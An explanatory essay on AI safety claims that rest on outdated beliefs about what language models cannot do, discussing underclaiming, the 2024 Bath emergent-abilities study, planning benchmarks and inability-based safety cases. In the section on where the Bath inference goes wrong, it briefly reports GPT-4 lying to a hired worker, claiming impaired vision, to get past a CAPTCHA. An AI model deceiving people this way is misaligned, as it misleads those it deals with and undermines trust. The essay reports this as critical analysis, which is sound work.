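# Safety claims built on outdated beliefs about what language models cannot do

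## How a belief about what models cannot do becomes a safety claim

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write new text. Researchers, critics, companies and governments try to judge how dangerous these models are, and many start from something they believe a model cannot do, such as making a plan or using software. But models change quickly and tests can miss abilities, so some judgements about risk have rested on limits that newer models no longer had, or that the tested models never had.

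### Models and tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, a model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Its context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once.

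A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, so a model at the frontier one year can be well behind the next. A reasoning model is one trained to work through a problem at length in writing before it answers. Such models have been common since late 2024. Developers can also put a model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in repeated steps, so that it can search the web or run a program and then act on the result.

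Researchers measure ability mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. They call a benchmark saturated when models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and training that testers use to get a model's best performance. A model that fails a task when it has to answer at once may pass when it can write out its working or check its answer with a program.

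### The inference

The argument that links ability to danger has a simple form:

1. Language models cannot do X.
2. A given harm requires X.
3. So, for now, nobody needs to guard against that harm.

The first line is a capability limit, a statement that a model, or language models in general, cannot do something. The last line is a safety claim, a statement about how dangerous a model is or which dangers need to be tested for or guarded against. The argument is valid, so the conclusion holds for as long as both premises are true.

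AI companies rely on this reasoning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. The simplest kind for AI is an "inability argument" that the system is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries. Buhl and colleagues found this argument implicit in the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had published by 2024. Those policies list dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each, and call for extra protection once a model crosses it. Below the threshold, the companies rely on the model's weakness to prevent serious harm.

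The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability needs a good deal of support. In the version given in *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024), a red team, a group of people who look for ways to misuse or break a system, lists strategies that could lead to an unacceptable outcome. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategies either. Even if the model still fails after developers train it on these tasks, the failure shows safety only if three more conditions hold: the training must reliably bring out whatever ability the model has, the model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and the red team must be about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the users and the model itself would be.

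A careful inability argument also holds only for a limited time. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example with a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompts and scaffolds, plus some additional training. It requires a new safety case once a system has used up that margin. They expected developers to eventually need other arguments, based on safeguards or on the model's own tendencies. For biological weapons, this happened quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to novices seeking such weapons.

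Everyday versions of this argument leave out most of these details. Someone who writes that language models cannot plan has not said which model they mean, when it was tested, or how hard anyone tried to get it to plan. The second premise, that a model without the ability cannot cause the harm, can also fail, because a person or another program may supply the missing ability. But new evidence most often overturns the first premise, that the model lacks the ability.

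### Three ways a capability limit fails

A superseded result is a finding that was true of the models tested but no longer holds for newer ones. The experiment may have been excellent, and the only problem is that later readers apply its result to newer models. Running the same test on a current model is usually enough to show whether the result still holds.

An overgeneralised result is a finding about particular models stated as a fact about all language models. It can be unsupported on the day it appears if a stronger model was already available and nobody tested it. The data may still be sound, but the claim in the abstract goes beyond them.

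Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that hides what it can already do. The reported limit is then wrong even for the model tested, and repeating the same test on a newer model may reproduce the error. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Capability Frontier* that benchmarks in general have a related problem, because reporting one model's accuracy on a single run systematically understates what language models can do.

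It is hard to tell how much elicitation matters because few published tests change one thing at a time. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives a rough illustration using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems. It starts from a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting, averaged over 25 trials. It then applies nine downgrades of the kind common in academic papers, including less reasoning, a poorer scaffold and no tools, and arrives at an estimate of 9.9%. The paper has direct measurements for only three of the nine steps, and each of those also switched to an older model, so the drop mixes weak elicitation with weak models. The estimate still gives an idea of how much several modest, unreported handicaps can add up.

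Even companies that should know their own models well are open to the same criticism. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic under-elicit their models in tests for dangerous capabilities, and publish too little for outsiders to tell how much this matters. If so, the weak step in Clymer and colleagues' argument is the one that depends on good elicitation.

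### Bowman on underclaiming

Samuel Bowman, a New York University researcher in natural language processing (NLP, the study of how computers handle human language), called the wider pattern "underclaiming" in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). He used the term for scholarly claims that imply the best current systems are significantly less capable than they are. The published version of the paper appeared at the meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Dublin in May 2022.

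Bowman's main example concerns SQuAD, a benchmark on which a program reads a passage and answers questions about it. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that a simple algorithm could fool many of the best programs, but not people, by adding distracting text to the passages. Their finding was important and lowered expectations across the field. However, the programs they studied had been trained only on the SQuAD examples. From 2018 researchers instead started with models already pre-trained on large amounts of general text. Bowman compared the best 2017 system with two of these newer models on the original questions and on Jia and Liang's two altered versions. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well an answer matches the correct one.

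| System | Year | Original SQuAD | First altered version | Second altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

On the first altered version, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 in two years. Adding the distracting text still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points, compared with 42 for ReasoNet. But a reader who knew only the 2017 figure would have badly misjudged the systems of 2019, and Bowman knew of no results on this test from the best systems of 2021.

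Papers kept citing the 2017 result as though it were still current. Bowman's most prominent example is an award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen, which used the result to support a statement about the unpredictable behaviour of "current deep learning systems". In the terms set out above, a superseded result had become an overgeneralised one through citation, without any new experiment.

Bowman then checked how old the models in new research were, using a random sample of ten papers on pre-trained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a major NLP conference. None of the ten studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which dates from autumn 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the publication of its analysis was nearly three years. The sample was small, and a similar check of a conference in late 2021 found a median of two years. Bowman also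 granted that good analysis takes time and that researchers have reason to keep using a model on which they can reproduce earlier effects.

Researchers who stayed with BERT could still be badly wrong about what newer models can do. Bowman pointed to Winograd schemas, short puzzles that ask what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" must be the trophy, which a reader can tell only from common sense about objects. On one set of these puzzles, BERT did slightly worse than chance. DeBERTa, a newer model with a nearly identical design, got 96% right. Researchers could have run most of their BERT analyses on DeBERTa without changing their methods, and they would have reached the opposite conclusion about this ability.

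Two other habits the paper describes have less to do with outdated evidence. Some authors cited a philosophical argument about meaning by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller as if it were evidence of how models perform on tasks. Others misread adversarially collected tests, for which people question a particular model and keep the examples it gets wrong. That model scores zero on the test by construction, and similar models score poorly. In his slides *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman adds that the same method could produce a test on which a given human scores zero, because careful people make occasional errors and disagree over borderline cases. A low score on such a test helps to find weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often a model fails on ordinary examples.

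### The lag since 2021

Newer and much larger studies suggest that Bowman's small sample was not a fluke. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 research records published between January 2023 and June 2026. In the 5,775 records with a model that could be dated, the average time from the release of the newest model named to publication rose from about four months to about eighteen. That is shorter than Bowman's three years, but successors now replace model families every six to nine months. Randomised trials, the studies that doctors and regulators trust most, tested models with a median age of 21 months.

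Randomised trials were further behind than other work mainly because of which models researchers chose to test, and slow research explains little of the difference. Of the trials, 62% evaluated a model family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of models still under development, trials were no further behind than other work, although only 22 trials fell into that group.

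Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far tested models lagged behind the frontier in ability instead of months. They identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science, and placed the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points below the frontier at the time of the test, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. Its exact size is uncertain because most papers do not include the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date six months before publication. In the 746 usable papers that included a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. The direction of the result was the same under every assumption they tried.

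They also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts stated their conclusions about AI or language models as a class instead of the models tested, and that this was becoming more common. This finding bears even more directly on safety claims. Of the full papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Readers of the rest cannot tell whether the model or its settings caused a failure. The audit does not show that any particular conclusion is false, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the tests on newer models, where some of the failures would no doubt persist.

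### Why Bowman thought it dangerous

Modesty about what systems can do may look harmless, or even responsible. In an interview with the Stanford linguist Chris Potts (*Podcast episode*, 2023), Bowman said his colleagues generally treated overstating a system's ability as a serious offence, while understating it seemed excusable or even desirable.

Bowman's first worry was about harms that were already happening. Companies were using language systems to screen job applicants and moderate posts, and typical systems showed serious racial and gender bias. If a critic tries to discourage these uses by stressing how little the systems understand, managers can see for themselves that their system does what the company wants, particularly when other people bear the harm. They then have less reason to listen when the critic correctly says that the system is biased. Bowman therefore thought underclaiming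 was a poor tactic even for people concerned only with present-day harm.

Bowman also worried that researchers would not prepare for the effects of language technology. Many of the largest effects he foresaw, from upheaval in medicine and law to mass surveillance and misinformation, depend on the technology working well. Technical and legal work to prepare for them has to begin years ahead, and researchers who believe their systems barely function will see no reason to start. He included catastrophic risks from highly capable AI here, though he called none of the arguments for them conclusive. If these fears are sound, NLP researchers should be shifting effort towards safety, and if they rest on a misunderstanding of where the technology is going, researchers should correct it before it misdirects money and regulation. His case does not depend on accepting the fears, because both responses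 require an accurate account of what current systems can do.

Bowman's remedy was a rule for authors and reviewers. Anyone who describes a model's failure on a test should make clear:

- what kind of model failed;
- whether it is significantly less capable than the best current systems in the field;
- whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it.

He deliberately proposed no matching rule for successes. Developers usually make sure that a new model can still do what the old one did, so a success tends to carry over to the next generation, while a failure often does not. The rule deals well with superseded and overgeneralised results but less well with under-elicitation, since an author could satisfy all three points while testing the best model available with a poor prompt and no tools.

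### Hype, incentives and the opposite error

Bowman's paper presents underclaiming largely as a well-meant reaction to hype. One reader of a draft he posted online accepted his criticism of the individual papers but doubted this explanation. Academics underclaim in many fields, including those with no hype to manage, and the reader attributed this to ordinary incentives. Authors want the existing method to look bad so that their own looks better, they want to be solving a real problem that nobody has solved, and they copy citations without checking them. Several of Bowman's examples fit this account. One paper cites Jia and Liang's 2017 result to motivate a new method for fixing the weakness. A wish to dampen enthusiasm does not explain this well, because the paper says that language systems cannot do something and then presents one that can.

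The paper on Delphi, a model for ethical judgements, reported that Delphi scored 91% on its test while the much larger GPT-3 scored 52%, close to chance. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 reached about 84%, but the abstract omits this figure. The 52% score came from under-eliciting a rival model, presumably to make Delphi look better.

Bowman largely agreed. An earlier draft had included a section on these motives, and he conceded that the published framing was too charitable to some authors. He kept it mainly because he thought it better to assume good intentions when scolding readers, and because a growing share of NLP research analyses models or builds datasets instead of proposing new methods, so the incentive to disparage competitors applies less clearly to that work.

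The incentive account seems to explain the cases in his paper better, and later data weakly support it. If researchers were picking weak models to deflate hype, papers with negative conclusions should test models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor looked for this difference and did not find it. However, they tested only the choice of model, not why researchers cite old failures. Cost, access and habit could all keep researchers on old models without any wish to make a point. The motive matters little for the safety claim, because it does not change whether the premise is true.

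Hype is still a real problem, as Bowman acknowledged. He cited a 2018 paper that claimed human parity in machine translation and, in his view, severely overstated the system's abilities. Benchmarks can also make models look more capable than they are. Fodor (2025) argued in *Line Goes Up?* that rising scores did not show a matching rise in general ability, because of limitations in benchmarks and in the models themselves. An inflated score can also cause harm if someone relies on the system.

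In their interview, Potts told Bowman that he gets messages from people who want to use his research models for tasks like judging job applications, when the model in question was trained on film reviews. He is tempted to tell them flatly that it cannot be done, even if that understates what some other system might manage. Bowman replied that his paper was about how researchers talk to each other, and that the honest evidence is already damning in a case like this, because anyone who tests a film-review model on job applications can show in detail how it goes wrong.

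## A 2024 study announced as proof that language models pose no existential threat

In August 2024 the University of Bath (2024) announced that large language models "pose no existential threat to humanity", saying that they cannot learn independently or acquire new skills. The university based this claim on *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, a study by Sheng Lu, Irina Bigoulaeva, Rachneet Sachdeva, Harish Tayyar Madabushi and Iryna Gurevych, from Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt. They presented it that month at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Bangkok. The British government had already cited an earlier version in a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

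### Emergent abilities and in-context learning

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody can predict it just by extending the trend from smaller models. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give three-digit addition as an example in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

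If the ability to add can appear that way, a dangerous ability might too, before anyone has thought to test for it. On a web page explaining their study, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues link this fear to the 2023 calls for a six-month pause in developing such models.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it happens while the model is in use and, unlike training, leaves the parameters unchanged. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) gives the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". The model answers 12, applying the pattern in the examples, which is to add one to the sum. In-context learning works even when the examples reverse the usual labels. If a prompt marks favourable film reviews as negative and hostile ones as positive, a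 model can label the next review the same way.

### What the study tested

Lu and colleagues suspected that researchers had been mistaking in-context learning for emergent abilities. Earlier tests often put worked examples in the prompt, or used models that had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further on many tasks written as instructions. A good score might therefore mean only that the model was good at following a demonstration.

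They therefore compared instruction-tuned models with base models, which have had only pre-training, both with and without examples. The most important condition was a base model with no examples, since any ability it showed must have come from pre-training alone. The tests covered 22 tasks and four model families: GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon. The 2023 preprint lists 18 models with between 60 million and 175 billion parameters, and more than 1,000 experiments. The scoring rule also accepted correct answers that were worded differently from the official one.

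Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on nearly every task. Two of the 14 tasks that earlier work had classed as emergent still qualified: Hindu Knowledge, which depends on memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests knowledge of language. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning, memory and skill with language together explain what the models can do, without a separate ability to reason.

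Instruction-tuned models were harder to explain, because they solve many tasks without examples. The researchers proposed that instruction tuning teaches a model to use in-context learning indirectly. A model asked to multiply two large numbers would behave roughly as if the prompt had first listed several worked multiplications. They called this implicit in-context learning and did not claim to know the mechanism.

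The study tested this idea by comparing Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model given no examples, with a GPT model that was given examples but had no instruction tuning. If both models relied on the same mechanism, they should succeed at the same tasks, and to a significant extent they did. This fits the theory, but the overlap could also arise because some tasks are easier than others for any language model.

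The supporting arguments are weaker. Lu and colleagues argue that models lack real reasoning ability, since they invent facts, depend on careful prompting and sometimes reach a right answer through contradictory steps. But people who can reason also misremember facts and make mistakes in their working.

### From the study to the announcement

The university's announcement called language models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". It said companies could keep deploying them without safety concerns, although people could still misuse them. It also said that as the models grew, they would get better at writing and following detailed prompts, but were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". Tayyar Madabushi said it would be premature to regulate on the basis of perceived existential threats.

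The abstract of the 2023 preprint had already said that the findings alleviated safety concerns before the press office announced the study, and the researchers' web page says that people can deploy these models without worrying about hidden hazardous abilities or an existential threat. But the researchers forecast only that making models larger would be unlikely, by itself, to produce emergent reasoning, which leaves open what a different kind of training might do. The announcement's forecast was also about larger models, but its opening sentence was about language models in general, however developers might train them.

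Darmstadt's press release, *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* (2024), was more cautious. It reported no evidence of complex thinking, which is a weaker claim than that such thinking will not develop. Both universities quoted Gurevych as saying that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". She said that the evidence did not support the claim that the complex thinking skills behind certain threats were emerging, and that researchers should focus on other threats, such as fake news.

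### Where the inference goes wrong

Written out in full, the argument from the experiments to the safety claim runs roughly as follows:

1. Without examples in the prompt, the base models in the study did little better than guessing at reasoning tasks.
2. So language models cannot reason by themselves and can only follow examples and instructions.
3. Larger models will not gain the ability to reason either.
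4. A model that only follows examples and instructions stays under its users' control.
5. An existential threat would have to come from abilities that nobody asked for or foresaw.
6. So language models pose no existential threat.

The second line turns a finding about GPT-3-generation models into a statement about all language models. This was already an overgeneralisation in August 2024, because GPT-4 had been available for more than a year. Lu and colleagues could not test GPT-4 because OpenAI had not released its base version. They expected their findings to hold for it, since it also invented facts and contradicted itself. The third line extends the claim further, to models that nobody had built yet.

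The main test is also poorly suited to judging safety. It gave base models no examples, which was a sensible way to find out whether an ability comes from pre-training alone. In a safety test, the same choice would be under-elicitation. Testers who want to know whether a model could help with an attack have to include examples, which an attacker can also write, along with tools and anything else that might improve the result. If in-context learning really does explain most of what models can do, that is hardly reassuring, because a better prompt might bring out abilities that nobody has yet seen.

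Following instructions does not keep a model under control either. A user may give it a harmful instruction, or it may carry out a harmless one in a harmful way. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers told GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, by hiring a person. The model falsely told the worker that it had impaired vision. The researchers had set the goal but had not wanted the model to lie. Bonial and colleagues argue that in cases like this, prompts can bring out "strategic" behaviour without the model having any intent. They may be right about the cause, but the model still deceived the worker.

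The fifth line conflates how an ability arises with whether it is dangerous. If developers deliberately train a model to find weaknesses in software, its skill will be no surprise but can still do a great deal of damage. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that confusion about what "emergent" means and implies has hampered discussion among journalists, researchers and members of Congress.

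A well-known paper by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford had led to a similar safety claim in 2023. They argued that sudden jumps in ability come largely from scoring rules that give no partial credit, and that improvement looks smooth under a gentler rule. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that people could perhaps stop worrying about models being unpredictable. Berti and colleagues doubt the result, because the gentler rule counts 2724 as only a one-token error when the correct answer to a sum is 9724. Even if the result holds, smooth improvement only makes a dangerous ability easier to predict.

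### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, a month after the announcement. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, rather than simply making an existing model larger. The narrow forecast that size alone would not produce reasoning may therefore still be correct. But policymakers who had read that complex reasoning was highly unlikely would have been badly prepared for the reasoning models that followed.

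Berti and colleagues report that o3, a successor to o1, scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, outperforming human experts. They conclude that such advances cast doubt on the 2024 study's relevance. Reasoning has improved a great deal since then. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

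None of this refutes the finding about in-context learning. A reasoning model has been trained extensively to solve problems, so its scores cannot show what a base model gains from size alone. Lu and colleagues made the same point about instruction-tuned models. But the safety claim was about language models as people use them, and people mostly use models that have had a lot of post-training.

### What the researchers said later

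In January 2025, three of the study's five researchers published a follow-up, *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models and compared them with the base versions. The tuned models tended to do well on the same tasks that the base models could do with examples in the prompt, which supports the idea that instruction tuning mostly helps a model use what it already has. The researchers also suggested that pre-training data limits what tuned models can do, as it does for base models. But they worked with small LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, which had 7 or 13 billion parameters and no reasoning training. The correlation shows that the same tasks tend to remain difficult, but not how far more training could raise the scores. The researchers also noted that o1 still failed at some tasks that need reasoning and planning.

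A month later, Tayyar Madabushi (2025) repeated the safety claim in a post for policymakers, *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*. He wrote that a completely different technology might one day pose such a threat, but that nothing suggested this was likely or even possible. The post appeared five months after o1 and does not mention reasoning models.

Gurevych and Bigoulaeva did test two Chinese reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero, and TU Darmstadt reported in *Putting Deepseek Models to the Test* (2025) that both struggled with questions in unusual formats. By September 2026 Gurevych was telling the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that science would in future be "AI first". According to TU Darmstadt's *Press coverage*, she argued that people's ability to verify and control these systems will decide whether responsibility stays with people. In 2024 she had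 said that "we can control the learning process of LLMs very well after all". The two statements are compatible, since the first is about controlling how a model learns and the second is about controlling how scientists use it, but in the later one she does not take control for granted.

Tayyar Madabushi's position has narrowed. In an October 2026 version of his paper with Bonial and Torgbi, he argues that language models extrapolate from their training data, with the prompt steering them towards the relevant part. On this account, models can understand a rule and use it in familiar settings, but cannot reliably apply it to a new kind of problem. The claim covers only text-only models. It excludes agents and models with tools, which the paper's authors say can have materially different capabilities, and so leaves out many of the systems that worry safety researchers most. Bonial and colleagues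 say it would count against their account if a model kept solving new problems after testers had ruled out help from familiar patterns in the training data.

They maintain that existing results do not meet this condition, but much of their evidence is old. One of their main examples is a 2023 test of whether models could spot a social blunder in a short story. The best models, two versions of Flan-T5 from 2022, scored 0.4, while children aged nine to eleven averaged 0.82. Another example is a 2024 paper on altered tasks, such as addition in base 9. Bonial and colleagues describe the models in that paper as the largest currently available. Bowman complained of this habit in 2021. Newer models may fail the same tests, but the old scores are not enough to establish that.

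### The Brookings article

The Brookings article of July 2025 also played down existential risk, but on the grounds that progress was slowing. It argued that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. GPT-4.5 was only a modest improvement, and OpenAI's latest reasoning models made up answers more often than its earlier systems. In a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The article found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. It concluded that there was plenty of time to make advanced systems safe, and that other harms were more urgent.

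Many people came to share this view. The podcast host Rob Wiblin recalls that forecast timelines for transformative AI shortened sharply in early 2025, after o1 and o3, then lengthened in the second half of the year to beyond where they had started. The article acknowledged that longer reasoning was still improving results in science, mathematics, logic and coding, but it treated these as limited exceptions to the slowdown, even though they are the skills that AI research mostly requires. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research.

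The Brookings article reasoned better about what would follow if models did improve. Like Tayyar Madabushi, it describes AI models as tools that do only what people tell them to do, but it doesn't conclude that they are safe, because developers can specify a task badly and a capable system may then pursue it in ways they never intended. The article calls this alignment problem unsolved, supports continued research on it, and says that safety measures will become necessary as general intelligence approaches. Its mistake was about timing, and correcting it would give readers reason to start the safety work sooner.

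## Planning

Planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. A system that set out to do harm by itself would presumably need to plan, so some critics of AI risk have taken evidence that language models cannot plan as a reason to think them harmless. That evidence was good when researchers collected it, but it came mostly from models released before late 2024. The best models of 2026 solve standard planning problems about as well as specialised planning software.

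### A problem with four blocks

AI researchers usually test planning on small artificial problems. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, give an example with four coloured blocks:

- Start: the red block is on the blue one and the yellow block is on the orange one. Blue and orange are on the table.
- Actions: a hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down, take it off another block or stack it on one. The hand holds one block at a time and can only take a block that has nothing on top of it.
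- Goal: the orange block is on the red one.

The shortest plan has four steps: take yellow off orange, put yellow on the table, pick up orange, and stack it on red. GPT-4's plan was also valid, but it had six steps because it first moved the red block to the table.

A simple program can check any such plan. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it changes. The program goes through the actions in order, rejects the plan if a precondition is false, and otherwise updates its description of the blocks. At the end it compares that description with the goal. A plan that began by picking up the orange block would fail at the first step, because the yellow block is on top of it.

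Other programs, called classical planners, search for plans quickly, and the plans they produce are always valid. Someone must first write out the starting state, the actions and the goal in a formal language.

### PlanBench and the scrambled names

PlanBench came from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. Its main test has 600 problems with three to five blocks. When the prompt included one worked example, InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8% of them and GPT-4 solved 34.3%.

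In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 was planning or only recalling similar text about blocks. They changed the names in the problems but kept the rules. In one version "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast", and in another the names were random strings. These changes don't affect a classical planner. With no worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems under the original names. It solved 1 with the misleading words and none with the random strings. The researchers concluded that its earlier successes probably came from pattern matching.

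Poor elicitation is unlikely to explain these results. The researchers tried ordinary English and the formal language, prompts with and without examples, and prompts that told the model to keep track of the blocks after every move. After they trained GPT-3 on 1,000 solved problems, it solved about 20% of the test. Of 50 people who each tried one problem, 39 succeeded. But the human test used only the ordinary names, so it does not show how well people would do with "attack" and "feast".

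GPT-4 did much better when a program checked each of its plans and reported the errors. Within 15 rounds of this feedback, it solved 41 of 50 blocks problems that it had previously failed. It also solved 35 of 50 failed problems about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane, but only 5 of 50 with misleading names.

This became the group's general position, set out in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). The paper argues that language models cannot plan by themselves but can suggest plans for a reliable program to check. It was meant to counter both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism, although its title states a limit of all language models.

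### The test of o1

Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, within about a week of its release in September 2024, far sooner than most researchers test a new model. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), where "LRMs" means large reasoning models, found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary blocks problems, 52.8% of the versions with misleading names and 37.3% of the versions with random strings. The best earlier model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, and no earlier model had reached 5% with misleading names. A longer study the next month, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern on the delivery problems, where o1-preview solved 94% with ordinary names and 52% with random ones.

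The new model still had clear weaknesses. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger blocks problems, each needing at least 20 steps. When the researchers made the goal impossible, it recognised this in 27% of cases and produced a complete but necessarily wrong plan in 54%. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 of the original problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

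Valmeekam and colleagues warned, based on these failures, that nobody should use a general reasoning system in safety-critical settings while it confidently produces wrong plans. They worried that people would rely on faulty plans, whereas the critics of existential risk were thinking of a system that makes effective plans for harmful ends.

### From "cannot plan" to "no threat"

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known critic to make this argument. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI becoming smart enough to threaten humanity was "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot. He said that language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world.

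He connected planning to safety more directly in a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder, LeCun argued that the danger arises only if systems become autonomous, and that language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan. He has a separate argument that small errors accumulate as a model writes, but this one needs only two premises:

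1. Language models cannot truly plan.
2. An AI system is an existential threat only if it can act autonomously, which requires planning.
3. So language models are not currently an existential threat.

The first premise has to cover the strongest models in use, with whatever tools and scaffolds people give them, so a result about GPT-4 working alone is not enough. The second premise has to rule out a person or another program doing the planning while the model does the rest. "Planning" must also mean the same thing in both premises.

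LeCun limited his conclusion to the present. For smarter future systems, he proposed building in goals and guardrails that prevent certain actions. If the first premise is no longer true, his own argument implies that such protections should be in place now.

Saba, in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, gave a more detailed argument on the website of *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. The column, written after GPT-4 came out, sets aside harm that people cause by misusing AI and asks whether a model could be dangerous by itself. Its reasoning runs as follows:

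1. To cause harm, an entity must form a plan made up of subgoals.
2. Before it goes on to the second subgoal, it must know that it has achieved the first.
3. To know this, it must be able to tell what has become true.
4. Language models cannot tell what is true.
5. So they can never be harmful by themselves.

Saba is willing to suppose that a model could devise a plan, so his case depends mainly on the third and fourth steps. They hold only if a system needs some general grasp of truth to tell whether an action has worked. But a much narrower signal is often enough. A program that tries to copy a file gets an error message if the copy fails, and it can react to the message without any beliefs about the world. Similarly, in the 2023 experiment with the checking program, GPT-4 was poor at producing valid plans, but it could correct most of its failed blocks plans once the checking program reported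 what had gone wrong.

The first step is also too narrow. It covers only an entity whose goal is to cause harm, so it leaves out the problem of badly specified goals that the Brookings article raised. Even if every step had been true of GPT-4, the word "never" would extend the conclusion to models that nobody had yet tested.

### Language models against classical planners

By early 2025 the first premise was in some doubt. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from past planning competitions. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, each solved 63.4%. Models did well on problems about stacking blocks and running a lift, but badly on those about directing a robot bartender or a robot that tidies a house. Some successes may have come from memory, since the problems were old enough to have been in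 the training data.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, reduced that risk by generating new problems. They first released the paper in November 2025 and revised it in 2026. They generated 45 problems for each of eight kinds used in the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all. Many were far harder than anything in PlanBench, whose blocks problems have at most five blocks. The new blocks problems had up to 477, and some problems in the set had known solutions of more than 1,000 steps.

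Each model had one attempt at each problem and no tools. A program checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, even if it wasn't the shortest. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. LAMA is a common baseline in this research, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a section of the 2023 competition. The models also attempted a second version of every problem, with all the names replaced by random strings.

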